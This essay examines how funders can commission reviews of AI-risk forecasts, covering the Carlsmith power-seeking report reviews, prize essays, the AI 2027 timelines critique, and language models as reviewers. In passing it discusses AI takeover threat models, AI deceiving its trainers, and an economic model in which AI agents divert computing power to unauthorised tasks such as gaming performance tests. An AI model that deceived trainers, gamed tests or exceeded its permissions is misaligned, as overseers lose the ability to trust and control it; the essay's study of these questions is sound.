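Suppose the funder choosing between an AI safety programme and an alternative worth 8 wants outsiders to check the programme's effectiveness. The analyst's figure is 0.1, meaning the programme removes a tenth of the risk.

The funder should start by writing a question about that one number, such as "What share of the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2070 would this programme remove, compared with a world in which we don't fund it?" The last clause makes reviewers consider whether other donors would pay for the work anyway. A vaguer question, such as "Is our model reasonable?", would let them comment on whatever interests them. Reviewers should give a range as well as a best estimate.

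The funder should also write down what result would change the decision before seeing any answers, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome one. With the risk at 10%, the two options tie when effectiveness is 0.08, so the funder could commit to choosing the alternative if the reviewers' average is below 0.08.

Reviewers need the data and code, but anyone making a blind estimate should get them only after giving it. Reviewers also need to disagree with each other, so a panel might include one expert known to think safety research achieves a lot, one who thinks it achieves little, and one from another field with no stake in the answer. Someone other than the model's author should choose the reviewers. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to get the sort of adversarial checking that climate models get, from institutions independent of the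 organisations whose future the models predict.

Finally, the author should publish a reply listing each criticism, whether the author accepts it, and the model's output after each correction, so that readers can see which corrections mattered.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's six-step argument in 2021. Carlsmith published most of them with his replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and added others later. Twelve are now public, and an academic economist asked to keep a thirteenth private. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) summarises answers that the forecasting company Good Judgment collected from 21 superforecasters in 2023.

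| Premise | Carlsmith | Range among the 12 reviewers | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all humans lose power permanently | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
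| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The ranges for premises 2 to 6 leave out Nate Soares, who combined several of the steps. The range for the last premise also leaves out an anonymous reviewer who may have misread it.

The median reviewer's overall figure was about 3%, not far from Carlsmith's, but the highest was millions of times the lowest. Judged by the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest, reviewers differed most on the third and fifth premises, mainly because the philosopher David Thorstad gave them 0.1% and 0.5%. He wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that people would lose power permanently. Without Thorstad and the anonymous reviewer, reviewers differed most on the first and fourth premises, where the highest answer was nine or ten times the lowest, compared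 with about five times on the third and fifth.

Even two fairly moderate reviewers can disagree on nearly every premise. The forecaster Eli Lifland put the overall risk at 30% and Leopold Aschenbrenner put it at 0.5%, a ratio of about 58. The fifth premise accounts for a factor of 4, the first for 2.6, and the other four for less than 2 each. If the two had agreed on the fifth premise, their totals would still have differed fourteenfold.

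The written comments help to explain such gaps in a way that a table of probabilities can't. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that competing AI systems would keep each other in check, as rival countries and companies do. Carlsmith replied that this wouldn't help people who could no longer compete with any of the systems. He pointed out that chimpanzees have lost power to humans as a group, even though no single human rules the world. The exchange narrowed the disagreement to whether people would stay competitive using the AI tools they can control.

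Reviewers also challenged the structure of the argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low and wanted an argument that starts from what has to go right for humanity to survive.

The procedure's main weakness was that reviewers saw Carlsmith's probabilities in the report before giving their own. Of the 11 who gave a separate probability for the second premise, four gave exactly his 80%. They may simply have agreed with him, but answers given without seeing his would have been more informative. It helped that reviewers sent their answers to a colleague of Carlsmith's and could add remarks that he wouldn't see.

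The superforecasters' total was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, but they thought the dangerous situation was more likely to arise than he did and far less likely to end in catastrophe. Multiplying their medians for the first three premises gives 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three, the product is 0.5%, compared with his 25%. A funder who compared only the totals would have missed these differences, and might have paid for more research on when powerful AI will arrive instead of on whether people could recover from a failure.

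The reviews don't seem to have influenced Carlsmith's estimate much. Seven of the ten reviews he published in December 2021 gave a total below 5%, but by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate above 10%. After seeing the superforecasters' answers, he moved "somewhat" towards them. He explained that their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, that nobody has tested superforecasters' accuracy on such distant questions, and that he had already allowed for thoughtful people giving lower numbers than he did.

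Those are reasonable points, but the last is hard to check. Carlsmith acknowledged that if higher answers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower ones should reduce it, by an amount that depends on how surprising they were. But he hadn't written down what he expected them to say. A one-line prediction beforehand would have made the point easier to check.

### What the prize contests produced

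The Future Fund's contest was better designed in that it published its thresholds, but FTX collapsed before the contest had any winners. The fund had also started the superforecaster review of Carlsmith's report, and that review continued under Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's replacement contest paid $225,000 to six essays in 2023:

| Prize | Winners and their arguments |
|---|---|
| $50,000 each | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow: interest rates suggest that investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope: human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape its developers' control |
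| $37,500 each | David Wheaton: AI is unlikely to deceive its trainers by default. Zach Freitas-Groff: estimates of AI takeover from comparable past events |
| $25,000 each | Michael Cohen: training AI to imitate people is probably safe. Alex Bates: uncertainty about the inputs makes low-risk worlds more likely |

Before the contest, Open Philanthropy said that its judges' probabilities of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%. It doesn't seem to have published matching figures afterwards, and it warned that the judges didn't endorse every winning entry's conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any judge's probability changed, though asking the judges for their numbers again would have taken very little effort.

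The contest rewarded essays for being informative, not for changing a number by a stated amount. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* surveyed 42 forum readers and put the risk at 1.6%. If the contest had paid for changing the number, and the essay had convinced the Future Fund of that figure, it would have earned $1.5 million, sixty times what Bates received.

Bates thought that other people had missed the point because forum writers seldom analyse uncertainty formally. Prizes are good at attracting arguments that have been overlooked in this way. But ordinary readers, commenting without pay, found the problems with how Bates had averaged the answers, so a contest needs a stage of public criticism before the judges decide.

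At least two of the winning essays were already public when the contest opened. A prize can bring existing work to a funder's attention, but it isn't a reliable way to get new work on a particular neglected input. Commissioning someone is better for that.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-documented public review of an AI forecast concerns the model that AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model predicts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The team said hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario, though some saw only parts of it. It also published the code and offered to pay for corrections.

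In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code. The simpler of the model's two methods extends the growth of METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. It starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In roughly 40% of the simulations, each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

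4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029.

The starting point therefore hardly matters. Lifland, one of the model's authors, set the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes, which take 37 months. A Reddit user tried starting the model at 15 nanoseconds. That requires about 36 more doublings, but by the formula they add only 8 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, they would add more than 13 years. (These figures leave out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.)

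titotal also objected that the 10% was the same in every simulation. By the formula, a value of 5% would delay the superhuman coder from 37 months to 51, and 15% would bring it forward to 28. Since the model gave this number no range, its Sobol index and EVPPI would both have been zero, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

There were other problems:

- Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the authors had estimated that AI tools had sped progress up by 3% to 30%.
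- The second method seemed to use a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills. In the code, the forecasters set the relevant date themselves.
- A graph that the team had shared as its prediction didn't come from the model.
- Another accelerating curve fitted the past data just as well, but predicted a horizon of a few months in 2030 instead of an infinite one.

The second and third are mismatches between the model and its description, which a reviewer without the code could hardly have found. They were easy to miss even with the code. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had already experimented with the code and distrusted the curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but hadn't noticed many of the other problems.

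Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo first replied in a comment that the critique wouldn't significantly move their overall median. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. AI Futures Project then published a longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The team paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Titotal had found a bug in how the code calculated how much AI speeds up research, and fixing it delayed the median by 9 months. Together, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler method with Lifland's inputs, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

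The team defended its growth curve. It admitted that its published reasoning had been underdeveloped, but said it should have put more weight on accelerating growth. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that acceleration had already started in 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

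The forecasters' own median dates for AGI also changed, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

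Lifland attributes his July 2025 move partly to corrections to the model. The later changes also reflect new evidence and a new model, so they are not all due to the critique.

Since then the forecast dates have moved earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.) AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the team's forecasts slightly again. It estimates that AI is advancing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The forecasts now assume that only technical limits slow AI down, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

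The team now gives less weight to the time horizon. It calls the method's weaknesses "huge", partly because people disagree so strongly about the growth curve. Its favourite replacement is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simplified version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂[ (final uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1) ]

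Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which give about 21 months. The forecast now depends heavily on the current uplift. A METR study found values of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks these are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, which is probably too high because employees may overrate their tools. The formula gives 44 months with a current uplift of 1.04 and 13 months with 4. A reviewer today should therefore start with the current uplift and need not review the old curve.

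Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because forecasts based on uplift, company revenue and the time horizon all gave him similar dates. But he guessed the inputs to all three, and the team admits they may have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views. Estimates by people who hadn't seen his dates would be better evidence.

In 2025, Lifland's own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain errors he didn't know about. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

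### Paid evaluation at The Unjournal

The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded by the economist David Reinstein, pays experts to evaluate research that is already public. It posts their reports and ratings online, usually with a reply from the authors. Evaluators give a range with each rating to show how sure they are. Because The Unjournal doesn't publish papers itself, evaluators can concentrate on how far to trust a paper instead of whether to accept it. It chooses papers partly by how much they could affect important decisions. One paper it chose was the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its long-run tournament about existential risks. A revised version of the report later appeared in a forecasting journal.

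A separate Unjournal project, Pivotal Questions, is closer to what a funder needs when a decision depends on a particular number. The Unjournal asks organisations which uncertain questions affect their choices and helps them make each one precise enough to estimate. It then looks for relevant research and asks evaluators what they believe about the question after reading it. If the organisation states its own belief before and after the review, anyone can see whether the review changed it.

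So far the questions have come mostly from areas such as animal welfare and global health, for example how cheap cultured meat could become. There seem to be no published figures on how often the answers have changed a grant. The approach should work well for AI risk questions that have research to evaluate, such as uplift. There is little research on the effectiveness of AI safety spending, so the money is probably better spent on a panel that makes a new estimate.

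### AI systems as reviewers

Language models are cheap, fast and always available, so they are attractive when human reviewers are scarce. Researchers already use them in work on AI risk. Gan had Anthropic's Claude derive and check the algebra in his model of racing laboratories, and checked all the output himself. Checking the algebra can catch a mistake in a derivation, but it can't test the 75% probability of catastrophe that he borrowed.

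Using a model to estimate the number itself is more ambitious. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026) builds an economic model in which companies' AI agents can divert computing power from useful work to unauthorised tasks, such as gaming a performance test. Diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits every company. That risk makes useful work less rewarding for the agents, which encourages more diversion. In some versions of the model, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

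Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, had no data on how strongly agents favour the unauthorised task, so he asked leading language models for plausible values. Their central values imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion "for now", while the adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. He calls the exercise exploratory and says measuring these quantities properly would need a careful statistical design.

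The exercise produced explicit ranges that other people can now challenge, but it is weak evidence that the central values are right. Because language models learn from much of the same writing, several models that agree may be repeating one source. If n answers have errors with a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.8, ten answers are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A developer's training could also easily affect how its model answers questions about misbehaving AI.

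A test called TASTE gives some evidence about AI judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

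With 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 matches. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the more models researchers test, the more likely one is to reach 60% by luck. TASTE is therefore good evidence that current models shouldn't choose between research proposals by themselves, or assess how much good a safety programme will do, which takes similar judgement.

A model that is poor at ranking proposals could still be very good at finding errors in numbers, because many of these errors, such as Hazem's miscopied risk and NunoSempere's faulty conversion, can be checked against a definite answer. Neither TASTE nor Pinter tested this.

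Reviewers could test an AI with planted errors, which the British energy department uses to train its staff, as long as someone also counts the false alarms. The errors should be new, because a model that finds the bug in the original *AI 2027* code may have been trained on titotal's critique. If the AI passes, it can trace sources, convert units and rerun code for every number. People would still have to confirm each error it reports and judge the numbers that no source can settle.

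### Uneven rigour

People check results they dislike more carefully than results they like. This can make an estimate worse even when every correction is right. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and a model contains one error that doubles its answer and another that halves it. The errors cancel, so the model gives 10% by luck. A critic who thinks the risk is exaggerated finds the first error, fixes it, stops looking and reports 5%.

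The dispute over *AI 2027* shows why this is hard to judge from outside. The corrections to the simpler method moved the date later by more than two years, and the critic, titotal, had doubted the forecast from the start. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi thanked titotal for an unusually thorough critique but pointed out that other claims about AI, including reassuring ones, rarely get such scrutiny. Zvi also thought titotal had sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

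Errors also occur in the other direction. AI Futures Project mentions that correcting some key inputs to an earlier model of AI progress, by Tom Davidson, brings its median date for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo also challenged a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI that assumed transformative AI would need 100 million to 10 billion times as much computing power to run as GPT-4. Kokotajlo expects transformative AI soon and titotal doesn't, and each found the kind of mistake that their own view led them to suspect.

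The best argument for choosing reviewers who disagree is that each has a motive to look for errors where the other doesn't, as the sceptics and worried participants had in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate. The funder should also choose which numbers to review by their decision weight, before anyone knows which way an error would push the result. It should have the reviewers apply the same checks to inputs that raise the answer as to inputs that lower it.

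Particle physicists go further, often adding a secret offset to their data and removing it only when the analysis is finished, so that nobody can stop looking for errors as soon as the answer seems right. A modeller could do the same by multiplying the model's output by a hidden factor while reviewers work on the code.

It also helps to record the direction of every error. If errors were equally likely to go either way, eight of them would all point the same way less than 1% of the time. Such a pattern is a reason to look again, but it can't show who is at fault. The author may have made only mistakes that helped the argument, or the reviewer may have looked only for mistakes of that kind.

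A number that replaces a rejected one needs the same scrutiny. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed with the advice but found it hard to apply without numbers. He pointed out that somebody deciding whether to go to law school has to act as if AGI is either near or far, since the cost comes first and the benefits arrive over decades. A funder who rejects a forecast of 2028 for lack of evidence and then acts as if the date were 2060 is relying on an unreviewed number.
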